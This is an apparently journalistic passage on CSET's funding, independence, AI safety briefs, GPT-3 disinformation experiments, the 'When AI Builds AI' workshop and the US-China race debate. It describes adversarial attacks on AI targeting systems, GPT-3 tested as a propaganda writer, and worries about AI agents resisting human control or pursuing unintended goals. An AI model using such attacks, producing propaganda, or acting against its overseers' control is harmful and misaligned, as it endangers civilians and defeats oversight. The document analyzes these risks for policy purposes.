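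Horizon also relied on some of the same people and money. In his September 2024 letter, Cruz noted that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, that Matheny, who ran RAND, sat on Horizon's board, and that RAND hosted some of its fellows. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI.

Cruz's worry about private salaries applies more to programs like this than to Buchanan's assignment. When a donor pays for a fellow's time in an agency and the government doesn't repay it, the donor is subsidizing the agency's work, even if the fellow takes instructions only from officials. Such a program can bring in young specialists whom an agency couldn't otherwise afford, but it also lets the donor decide which specialties to fund.

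## Handling AI safety and accidents as a security question

CSET's researchers wanted to reach government officials who buy, test and depend on AI systems, often with no training in AI. The AI safety community had studied how such systems fail, but many of its best-known arguments concerned machines far more capable than any that existed. CSET's researchers took the parts of this work that applied to current systems and restated them in terms of reliability, which defense officials already expect of aircraft and radios.

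### Four ideas for people who buy AI

Tim Rudner, a machine learning researcher and non-resident fellow at CSET, wrote a series of briefs called "Key Concepts in AI Safety" with Toner. An overview and briefs on robustness, interpretability and specification came out in 2021, and a brief on uncertainty followed in 2024. In the overview on CSET's website, they write that engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee that it will almost never fail, but that nobody could offer a similar guarantee for a system that learns from data.

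A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. An enemy can attack a system that isn't robust by using "adversarial examples", inputs designed to cause a mistake. In one experiment, researchers made advanced vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a hypothetical military case in which insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting program and use it to work out which painted patterns the program will classify as "enemy" and "non-enemy". They paint the "non-enemy" pattern on their own vehicles and the "enemy" pattern on school buses. The program raises an alert, and the analysts who make the final decision, under pressure and relying on the program's label, order strikes that kill 140 children.

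Interpretability concerns whether people can find out why a system gave a particular answer. Suppose a program that scans satellite images labels a compound as a missile base. An analyst would trust the label more if the program had recognized a launcher than a type of road that happened to run past most of the bases in its training images. Each answer takes millions or billions of calculations, so even the developer usually can't tell what it was based on. A seller's promise of "explainable" AI may not help much. In February 2025, CSET published a study of how researchers test such claims, because it was unclear how they did so in practice.

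Specification means telling a system exactly what its designers want. For example, a navy might train a model to make as few mistakes as possible on 10,000 sonar recordings, 10 of which contain a submarine. A model that always answers "no submarine" would be right 99.9% of the time and useless. If the navy instead counted each missed submarine as 1,000 mistakes, a model that always raised the alarm would score slightly better, with 9,990 mistakes to the first model's 10,000. But the crew would soon ignore it, which the scoring rule doesn't take into account.

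The last brief, Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), covers systems that "know what they don't know". It defines a model as calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its examples are eye scans and self-driving cars, but the idea applies equally well to targeting. If a calibrated program is 90% sure about each of 200 vehicles, it will misidentify about 20 of them, and a commander can decide whether that is acceptable. If developers trained the program on desert images and the army uses it in snow, it may still report 90% while misidentifying 100. Many models also have no way to answer "none of the above". A program whose only labels are "tank" and "truck" must divide 100% between them even when the image shows a tractor.

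One common remedy is to train several models and compare their answers. If five models put the chance that a vehicle is a launcher at 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92%, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point. If they answer 20%, 40%, 60%, 85% and 95%, it is about 28 points, a sign that the user should be careful. However, all five can agree and still be wrong. Another method, conformal prediction, can mathematically guarantee that, for example, 95 of 100 predicted ranges will contain the right answer, but only if the new data resemble the training data. That assumption is unreliable in war, since an enemy has every reason to create situations the developers never saw.

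### Twelve imagined accidents

Arnold and Toner's brief describes twelve fictional accidents, most based on real incidents. It uses a framework from DeepMind's safety team to sort them into failures of robustness, specification and assurance (the ability to monitor and control a system, which includes interpretability). Only two of the twelve are military, one about school buses and the other about a false missile alarm.

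In the second story, the United States has a missile defense system that can fire without human approval. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare. The system mistakes the glare for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects them, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. The story draws on a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted his computer's report of American missiles. In Arnold and Toner's version, no American officer is in a position to question the warning before the system fires.

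The other kinds of failure are clearer in the civilian stories. During a wildfire, navigation apps send drivers down streets that are empty because the residents have fled. The apps work as specified, but their designers didn't account for fires. In New York, software that assigns ambulances to hospitals suddenly sends them all to a few in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well before.

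Arnold and Toner expected severe accidents to be more likely under five conditions:

- **Competitive pressure**, which leads organizations to cut short their testing and training. They cited the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus.
- **Complex systems**, in which one error spreads through many connected parts.
- **Speed** that leaves no time for a person to step in.
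- **Untrained or distracted users**, who trust the system too much.
- **Many copies of one model**, so that a single flaw appears everywhere at once.

An armed force at war could easily meet all five. The first is also close to Danzig's worry about the pursuit of superiority.

They made four recommendations. The government should collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation, perhaps by promising companies confidentiality or by making some reports compulsory. It should pay for safety research, which received almost none of the billions spent on AI. It should develop standards and build a national testbed where anyone could stress-test a system. Finally, it should work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same accident risks.

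The scenarios explain how things can go wrong but not how often they will. A reader can't tell whether to worry more about the missile alarm or the ambulances, or whether either is likely enough to justify delaying a useful system. Accident reports could provide some of the missing data for civilian systems, but less for military ones, since armed forces keep many of their failures secret.

### Recording harm

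Arnold and Toner also worked with Sean McGregor and others to design the first classification scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Georgetown students applied the scheme to the incidents, according to the database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. Users could search for cases that affected racial groups differently or that harmed political systems.

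CSET later revised the scheme to record the harm, the technology, the organizations involved and the circumstances. Two people classify each incident independently, others review their work, and CSET checks a random sample before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. This makes the labels more consistent, but it can't add unreported incidents.

Recorded incidents had risen sharply by 2025. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) took this as a sign that efforts to prevent harm might be falling short, and blamed a poor understanding of how AI causes harm. The totals alone are weak evidence that these efforts are falling short. If recorded incidents triple while use of AI grows tenfold, the rate of harm has fallen by 70%. Journalists may also have become more interested in the subject. The individual cases are more useful, because an agency planning to buy a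 similar system can see what went wrong.

The records also cover people whom a security analyst might overlook. *AI Accidents* mentions wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and a hospital algorithm that may have given patients of color worse care. In one of its fictional stories, a skin cancer app fails Black users because its developers tested it mainly in northern Europe. CSET does address harm to civilians at home, then, but its remedies are mostly for institutions. None of Arnold and Toner's four recommendations would help a wrongly arrested man see the evidence against him or get compensation, which is where a civil rights lawyer would start. The accident framework also barely covers surveillance systems that do exactly what their operators want.

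### GPT-3 as a propaganda writer

CSET's CyberAI team also studied deliberate misuse of AI. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. It was not yet open to the public, so OpenAI gave the researchers free access. According to The Next Web (2021), they spent half a year testing whether it could do the work of a foreign disinformation campaign. A person wrote the prompts and often chose or edited the results, an arrangement the researchers called a human-machine team.

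CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, reported results for six tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Write a story from a headline | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
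| Invent conspiracy theories in the style of QAnon | Convincing style, unknown effect on believers |
| Write messages to divide racial or religious groups | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Change readers' opinions | Some success, with human help |

GPT-3 had more trouble with longer texts. When the researchers asked it for articles in the style of The New York Times, their classifier labeled only 52% as matching that style, according to an interview on CSET's website with Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers. The older GPT-2 did much better after extra training on suitable articles. In one news story, GPT-3 called President Trump "Mayor Trump", a mistake a human editor would catch.

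According to Dunhill's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (2021), the team tested persuasion by surveying 1,171 Americans. Respondents read short messages about sanctions on China or the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time. CSET reported that the share opposing sanctions was twice as large after respondents read five anti-sanctions messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. But Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) reported that readers were 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. If 20% of the control group opposed them, CSET's figure would mean that 40% of readers did, and Breaking Defense's would mean 30%. CSET's own summary is the better source, but the size of the effect is less certain than the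 headlines suggested. Micah Musser, another of the researchers, said nobody knew how long the effect would last.

The researchers had not claimed that GPT-3 could fool people on its own. The Next Web said it could not, and complained that press coverage had exaggerated the result. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers wrote that no existing system could replace all the staff of the Russian agency that interfered in the 2016 election. They worried about scale, because a few operators could now produce and test many versions of a message. They recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread such messages, because the text was hard to tell from human writing.

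Stanford HAI (2024) described a later, more careful test of persuasion, in which researchers had GPT-3 write about the same topics as six English-language articles from real covert propaganda campaigns. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterward. Americans found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda, and more so when a person improved the prompts and selected the best output. CSET's Josh Goldstein was one of the researchers, so the study was not an entirely independent check.

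Both studies measured the opinions of survey participants who were given the text to read, whereas real propagandists must first find an audience. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI made persuasive text easy to produce, but weaker evidence that it made propaganda campaigns succeed. CSET was right, however, that access to such models would spread. Katerina Sedova, a third member of the team, warned in 2021 that others were already copying them, and within four years anyone could download a much stronger one from DeepSeek.

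### Grants, agents and AI that builds AI

CSET's analysts seldom run experiments on AI models as the GPT-3 team did. For more technical questions, the center set up Foundational Research Grants, which pay outside researchers to study problems that could matter to national security in the long term. The program also gave CSET contacts among technical researchers as its interests moved toward frontier AI.

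In October 2024 the center published *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, the findings of a workshop on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The participants discussed what counts as an agent, how fast agents were improving, which risks they increase and where companies or governments could intervene. Agents make the problems in the earlier briefs more serious because they may send an email or delete a file before anyone notices a mistake, whereas a person may catch a chatbot's error before acting on it.

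In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on using AI to do AI research. Researchers from leading AI companies attended, along with forecasters, academics and people from government. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported that the companies were already using their best models, often before release, to build better ones. One participant had used AI tools to create about 1,000 practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

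The participants broadly agreed that automation could go much further and that this would bring two dangers. People would understand less of the research, so they might miss a model's flaws or unwanted goals. They would also have less time to respond to each advance. Most importantly, although participants disagreed about the likelihood of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, they accepted that one was possible and that governments should start to prepare for it.

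They disagreed about how likely this was, partly because they had different models of research in mind.

| Model | Progress in AI | Role of human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, making research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive | Falls toward zero |
| Fizzle | Automation increases, but the gains are too small to keep compounding | Shrinks, while AI levels off early |
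| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do limit the overall speed | Remains close |
| Expanding pie | Possibly very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Remains central |

Amdahl's law comes from computing. If AI can do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work 100 times as fast, research goes only 4.8 times as fast, because people still do the other 20% at the old speed. Even infinitely fast AI would make research only 5 times as fast. Someone who expects an explosion would reply that faster research will soon automate the remaining 20% too.

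This reply shows why new evidence may not settle the dispute. One side sees a model's failures as lasting obstacles and says the tasks AI has taken over were the easy ones. The other expects the next model to fix those failures and sees acceleration as AI takes over more tasks. The participants also disagreed about whether an AI that excels at AI research would be good at much else. Running a factory or developing a drug may require slow physical experiments and data that no AI company has. If so, governments would have some time to react.

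Toner and her co-authors suggested signs to watch for, including how long a task AI can complete, how companies divide their research spending, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They ranked research tasks from engineering through running experiments to proposing ideas and setting strategy, and knew of no tests for the top two levels. Because outsiders depended on what the companies chose to disclose, the report concentrated on transparency, though participants disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and her co-authors warned that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they shared.

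By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. This counts against the view, held by some observers in 2025, that AI was just another tool, like a spreadsheet. It doesn't show which of the four models is right, since even the slower ones allow for extensive automated coding. Better evidence would be AI choosing research directions well without human help, but companies still disclose little about that.

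In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In response, the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* called "pacing" vague and argued that slowing AI would have real downsides, but it treated the risks as serious. Khan, who co-wrote the CSET report, works at the institute. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* built on CSET's findings to propose that companies disclose their progress toward automation, how they manage the risks, and any incidents.

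### Loss of control in a security frame

Treating safety as reliability gives officials practical steps, such as writing tests into contracts, training operators or refusing a system that fails in snow. This approach works best for a system with a known job. The safety community worries most about a capable system that pursues goals nobody intended, and such a system might pass its tests.

CSET's early work barely touched on the danger of AI systems resisting human control. *AI Accidents* has one sentence about a system that learns to do this, but the story that follows is about an autopilot that engineers had designed to soften pilots' commands. *When AI Builds AI* discusses the danger directly, describing agents that might use automated research to advance their own goals and quoting leading scientists who warn of human extinction. Yet some of its policy options come from the security tradition,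 such as limiting rivals' computing power and gathering intelligence on foreign AI companies. Those measures could slow a competitor or reveal what it is doing, but they wouldn't help an American company keep control of its own system.

Security officials may now be more receptive to the subject than CSET's early choice of words implied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than half of those surveyed said the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they considered acceptable.

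Other critics think the military is lowering the standards that reliability depends on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that long-established principles of safety engineering would rule out many AI systems for military use, and that abandoning them under the pressure of an arms race endangers soldiers and civilians. It lists work by Toner among earlier critiques of the race but says they had not addressed this problem. The standards and testing that CSET calls for would partly answer the criticism by helping an agency find out whether a system is good enough. But Arnold and Toner did not say which military uses an agency should give up if no system is good enough.

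## Keeping independence from funders and from the AI safety community

Some critics distrust CSET's use of security language to discuss AI. They suspect that Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophic risks still drives the work of the think tanks it funds, however they describe that work. CSET replies that its analysts choose their own topics and reach their own conclusions.

### Staff, vocabulary and rules

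CSET hired many people from intelligence and defense. They included former CIA officers such as Hannas and Murphy, as well as Anna Puglisi, who, according to CSET, had advised senior officials as the National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia. Toner joked to ChinaTalk that colleagues from the intelligence community would rather be shot than go on Twitter. In October 2025, the center launched an advisory board. One of its six founding members, Alan Estevez, had run the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the chip rules.

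CSET's vocabulary suits government officials. In the center's annual report for 2025, Toner listed four priorities: the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in "national security missions", Project ATLAS, and the security and governance of frontier AI. Only the last is close to the AI safety community's main concern. Officials also pick up terms from CSET. Toner said one agency had been unsure whether to write "generative AI" or a similar term in an influential document, and that the agency told CSET its explainer had directly influenced the choice.

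CSET's analysts wrote about chip controls in 2020 but never published a forecast that AI would transform the world by a given year. Toner explained this to ChinaTalk by saying she had her "feet in two worlds". She came from the AI safety community, but most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI is close and will change everything. She wanted more research on the subject but preferred to call it "frontier AI" because she found the idea of AGI messy and contested. She said the gap between the systems people could test and the ones they feared had been huge two years earlier but had since narrowed enough for CSET's methods to be useful.

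Toner's views don't fit the stereotype of the safety community either. She thought AI might remain "jagged", very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely. She said a takeoff could still happen but was not her best guess.

Many people in effective altruism still considered CSET part of their movement. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an entry on the movement's online forum, notes that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CSET as one of four organizations for safeguarding the long-term future. Donors could therefore support CSET to help prevent catastrophe, while officials read its reports for information about China.

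CSET has written rules meant to keep donors from influencing its research. According to its *Funding Policy*, the research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and from gaps that staff identify. Employees must tell their managers about outside jobs, relationships and financial interests that overlap with their work. CSET records these in an internal register and reviews them twice a year and at the start of each project. If there is a conflict, the researcher may have to disclose it in the report or withdraw from the project. Georgetown's policy on financial conflicts also applies.

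CSET also says in the policy that it does not lobby or "advocate for policies", though its publications may assess which actions would improve security. In practice the difference is small, and many readers would call some of CSET's work advocacy. McFaul and Bresnick's article on chips argued for limiting China's access, and Toner told ChinaTalk that staff seek out policymakers and work with their teams on legislation.

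### From one large donor to several smaller ones

CSET publishes two lists of donors: an undated one that groups them by the total they have given, and one that covers gifts made in 2025. The table compares some of the donors that have the clearest interest in CSET's subjects.

| Donor | Total given | Given in 2025 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $10 million or more | Not listed | Catastrophic risks from AI |
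| Google.org | $1 million to $10 million | $1 million or more | Google designs AI models and chips |
| Eric Schmidt | $15,000 to $199,999, as Schmidt Sciences | $100,000 to $999,999 | Invests in technology companies |
| Apple | $15,000 to $199,999 | $15,000 to $99,999 | Buys advanced chips and manufactures in China |
| Leidos | $15,000 to $199,999 | $15,000 to $99,999 | Defense contractor |
| Forterra | $2,500 to $14,999 | $15,000 to $99,999 | Makes self-driving military vehicles |
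| Nvidia | $2,500 to $14,999 | $1,000 to $14,999 | Sells chips that US export controls cover |

The list of totals must be out of date, because Forterra gave more in 2025 than the total listed for it, but it still gives a rough idea of Open Philanthropy's share. The other donors together gave between about $7.9 million, if each gave the minimum for its band, and about $66 million, if each gave the maximum. Open Philanthropy's four known grants came to $105.25 million, so it provided between 61% and 93% of the total.

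It isn't on the 2025 list under either its old name or its new one, but CSET may still have had money from the earlier grants, which it had expected to last through that year. By the same method, the 2025 gifts came to at least $2.4 million. CSET's 49 resident staff would cost $4.9 million a year at only $100,000 each, so either the largest gifts were well above the minimum or the center was still spending older grants. Google.org and Craig Falls, an individual donor, were the only donors of $1 million or more, and together gave at least 31% of that year's total.

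With more donors, CSET depends less on any one of them. But several of the newer donors sell chips or software, which Open Philanthropy does not. Nvidia's gift is probably the least important, though it looks the most awkward for a center that studies chip controls. It was less than $15,000, or at most 0.6% of the 2025 total, and a few months later McFaul and Bresnick argued for limits that would reduce Nvidia's sales.

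The influence of Google's support is harder to judge than that of Nvidia's. Google designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's and models that compete with China's, so it could gain from strict controls on Nvidia's exports. Outsiders can see that Nvidia's money didn't lead to a friendly report, but if CSET's researchers recommend something that suits Google, outsiders can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the money mattered. The best evidence that Google's money didn't matter is that Khan argued for chip export controls in 2020 and 2021, when Open Philanthropy supplied almost all the center's funds.

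Leidos and Forterra sell to the Pentagon, and CSET says its work directly informs the Pentagon's AI policies and its use of AI. CSET also runs a membership program, CSET Forum, through which companies and other supporters can "engage more deeply" with its experts. A supplier could learn a great deal from these conversations even if it never tried to change a report.

The register of interests does little to guard against these conflicts, because it covers individual employees and the donations go to the center. In their study of processors, Feldgoise and Dohmen disclosed their paid advice to a law firm. CSET could likewise state in each report on chips which chip companies and their customers had given it money.

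### Toner, OpenAI and "Decoding Intentions"

In 2021, while working at CSET, Toner joined the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. As a director she had duties to OpenAI's mission, but she also owed readers of her research an honest assessment of AI companies, including OpenAI. Both duties applied in October 2023, when CSET published "Decoding Intentions", which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels.

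The paper is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Its central idea, the costly signal, comes from the study of international relations. According to CSET's summary, this is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in money, reputation or political support, if it fails to follow through. There are four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
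- **Sunk costs** are costs the sender accepts from the start, such as building test facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, such as continuing checks on how data centers use AI chips.
- **Reducible costs** come up front but can shrink over time, such as research on models that people can interpret.

Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments, one on military AI and the other on AI that respects democratic values. The dispute was over the third, which is about companies.

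Toner and her co-authors discussed the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks. Researchers interested in those risks liked it, but the paper judged it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Rivals had hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google had created a faster route through its safety and ethics reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The paper said this showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", and that the cost to Anthropic in lost revenue made the signal credible.

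The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes this as an accusation that OpenAI had deliberately fueled the hype. The CSET paper actually states that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous preview. Its praise of Anthropic is open to question, because it is hard to know how much revenue a young company loses by waiting, and a delay can have several motives. Readers might also wonder about the paper's comparison, which favored Anthropic, because CSET's main donor was financed by one of Anthropic's early investors.

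Futurism, citing an email seen by The New York Times, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded Toner and said the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying that Altman later lied to other directors to push her off the board. By then, she said, they were already talking seriously about firing him. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and regarded the discussions as a normal boardroom debate.

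The paper may also have been a pretext for removing Toner. Willison (2023) reposted an argument by the writer Gwern that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. OpenAI had six directors, including Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Without Toner, the two would have needed only one more vote for a majority of the remaining five.

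On November 17, 2023, Toner and three other directors voted to remove Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. People speculated that the directors had wanted to slow AI down, as a critic of the safety community might expect. Toner denied this in a post quoted by Robison (2023) and has consistently said that the problem was Altman's honesty.

Toner's account gained some support in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn toward profit. Fortune (2026) lists Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, among the witnesses. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley said Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found for Altman's side, but the jurors were deciding Musk's claims, not who had told the truth about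 the paper. CSET has received at least $1 million from Musk's foundation, which is an uncomfortable connection, though Toner had given her account publicly two years before the trial.

The episode is mixed evidence of CSET's separation from the safety community. The paper took its concepts from diplomacy and addressed policymakers. But it judged companies partly by whether they avoided a race to release products, and such races are one of the safety community's main worries. Toner and McCauley later argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves. All of this was public, and a center trying to hide an interest in AI safety would be unlikely to have let an OpenAI director criticize OpenAI under her own name.

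### BGI's threats over the Puglisi report

People other than donors might also try to influence a think tank. On May 9, 2024, CSET published Puglisi's report on BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, and MGI, a maker of gene-sequencing equipment reportedly spun off from BGI. Puglisi had recently left the center. She found that most of the companies' shareholders had direct or indirect ties to the Communist Party, that government funds had invested in both, and that some of their leaders had also held state posts.

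BGI's lawyers wrote to her on June 17, accusing her of defamation and demanding a retraction. MGI's lawyers followed in July. BGI said it was a private company held by its founders and executives, and compared Chinese government investment in it to an American pension fund buying shares. The Pentagon lists BGI as a Chinese military company.

Puglisi (2024) complained about Georgetown as well as BGI in *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*. She said the university had promised support but refused to indemnify her against the companies' claims. Murdick, then CSET's executive director, replied that Georgetown stood "fully behind the report" and had a standing offer for its lawyers to represent her if anyone sued, but that she had chosen to hire her own.

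Both accounts could be true. National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats* (2024) explains that indemnity can include paying for a researcher's own lawyer, rather than just lending her the university's. Georgetown's lawyers might, for example, want to settle quickly to protect the university, while a researcher wants to defend every sentence. The offer would have protected Puglisi against the cost of a lawsuit but left her with less control over her defense.

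Murdick also said that a careful review had found no evidence against the report's conclusions. BGI had not sued by February 2025, according to *Chinese Companies Use Legal Threats to Halt Foreign Research* (2025). The article reports close to a dozen lawsuits or legal threats by Chinese companies against researchers in recent years. Threats can be costly even if they never reach court. ASPI, the Australian institute that also tracks research output, spent nothing on legal matters related to China in 2018 but later spent 219,000 Australian dollars a year, nearly 2% of its budget.

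Puglisi also complained about CSET's internal review. She testified that her paper met "scathing opposition" there, although five peer reviewers and a fact check had raised no problems. Colleagues told her some of her points were a "dog-whistle", a term for a coded appeal to prejudice. They also asked her to remove a passage on the weaknesses of Western financial databases as a source on Chinese companies. Other CSET researchers relied on such databases, so the objection may have been partly professional. Murdick defended difficult reviews as essential to such work. BGI quoted the "dog-whistle" remark in its defense.

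Puglisi thought her critics had an outdated view of China, in which its companies and universities worked much like American ones. She had a grievance and the review comments aren't public, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers were biased or only demanding. But she didn't blame Open Philanthropy or any other donor, and by her account, not everyone at CSET took a hard line on China. CSET published the report despite the objections and stood by its conclusions when the company threatened legal action.

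### The charge of a hidden agenda

Politico published the best-known version of the charge in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It described CSET as part of a network, with RAND, the Horizon Institute and others, through which Open Philanthropy was turning officials' attention toward catastrophic risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's principles for AI, feared that lawmakers would follow such advice without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind it. "It's all kind of hidden," he said. He and other critics worried that Congress would neglect harms AI was already causing, such as bias. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the charge more bluntly, saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

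This view has some support besides the donor's motives and the Founders Pledge recommendation. In 2023, Murdick testified to the Senate about long-term risks from AI. Open Philanthropy also funded some of the fellows who worked at CSET, through Horizon. An official reading a CSET report on Chinese chips probably doesn't know any of this.

But most of these facts were public. Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for funding CSET, and it is at the top of the center's list of donors. Tessa Baker, CSET's spokesperson, told Politico that the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms as well as long-term risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Both spokespeople had an obvious interest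 in saying so, but CSET's publications partly support them. Most are about China, chips, the workforce or military AI, and readers can check the evidence in them whatever the donor's motives.

Chip controls are a poor test of whether CSET has a hidden agenda, because people who fear China and people who fear uncontrolled AI can both support them. Subjects on which the two groups tend to disagree are more useful. For example, many in the safety community want to restrict models that anyone can download, but CSET's CyberAI team published work in 2025 on how such models help research and innovation. That is hard to explain if CSET's job was to spread the safety community's views. A count of CSET's recommendations on several such subjects, before and after each large grant, would be much stronger evidence than this one example.

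Testimony from staff would also help. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, who said that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to emphasize catastrophic biological risks to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The Hopkins center replied that it had worked on large-scale biological threats long before the first grant. The dispute is unresolved, but documents could confirm or refute Connell's specific claim. Puglisi, who criticized CSET under oath, described nothing similar.

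The most useful documents would be grant agreements, progress reports to donors and lists of rejected projects. The critics would be right if these showed a donor asking for a topic or a change to a conclusion, but CSET's account would be much more convincing if they showed researchers regularly turning down donors' suggestions. With almost no effort, CSET could also state in each report whether the idea came from an official, a donor or its own staff.

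The recent change in donors is a partial test of whether Open Philanthropy's money was the main reason for CSET's interest in AI safety. If it was, that interest should have faded as other donors became more important. Instead, CSET began recruiting for a frontier AI team in 2025, when Open Philanthropy was not among its listed donors. But Toner took over as director that September, so the growth of this work may owe more to her leadership than to the center's funding.

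## Whether the security framing reduces risk or feeds a race

Open Philanthropy shared Danzig's fear that chasing technological superiority would lead to accidents and arms races, and it funded CSET partly to reduce that danger. Yet the center is best known for its research on chip controls, which the Biden White House used to try to widen the US lead over China. Some critics conclude that CSET has made accidents and arms races more likely.

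### The objection and the people who make it

Critics argue that when analysts describe AI as a contest between states, officials try to get ahead. In their view, governments then excuse their companies from safety rules, rush AI into military use and distrust offers to cooperate. They conclude that the contest leaves everyone less safe, because an uncontrollable system could harm both sides. This argument counts against CSET only if the center helped start the contest or made it worse.

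In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, Davis accused think tanks such as CSET of casting AI as a new arms race to push a hawkish policy. Davis later argued in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025) that the chip controls had raised tensions without any benefit and sped up the Chinese progress they were meant to slow.

Some China specialists make a broader case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) calls CSET an early driver of Washington's focus on China and on chokepoints. Its most alarming argument is that when human-level AI seems near, neither government would know how close the other was, so either might attack the other's data centers rather than risk losing. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. This scenario resembles the "use it or lose it" attack that worried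 Open Philanthropy in 2019, but the essay offers no sign that either government has considered it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) includes a more concrete example from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is direct testimony that talk of a race can weaken the case for safety in China, though it comes from one person and concerns a White House document.

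People in effective altruism, who are CSET's natural supporters, disagree about whether it has helped. Some see the export controls as plainly hawkish and as preparation for later calls to race China to artificial general intelligence. Others remember the early CSET as a calming influence that showed officials China was less advanced than they feared. They find the controls harder to judge, because holding China back does not necessarily speed up American AI. Most of these accounts are recollection and rumor.

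### Who started the rivalry

American officials were worried about China before CSET existed. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, dated the change in attitude to the national security strategy of 2017 and the defense strategy of 2018.

By then, companies were also citing China to argue for government money and against regulation. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulation could put American companies behind Chinese ones. Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, paid for CSET's work and is also Transformer's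 main funder, so it pays for some of the criticism of that work.

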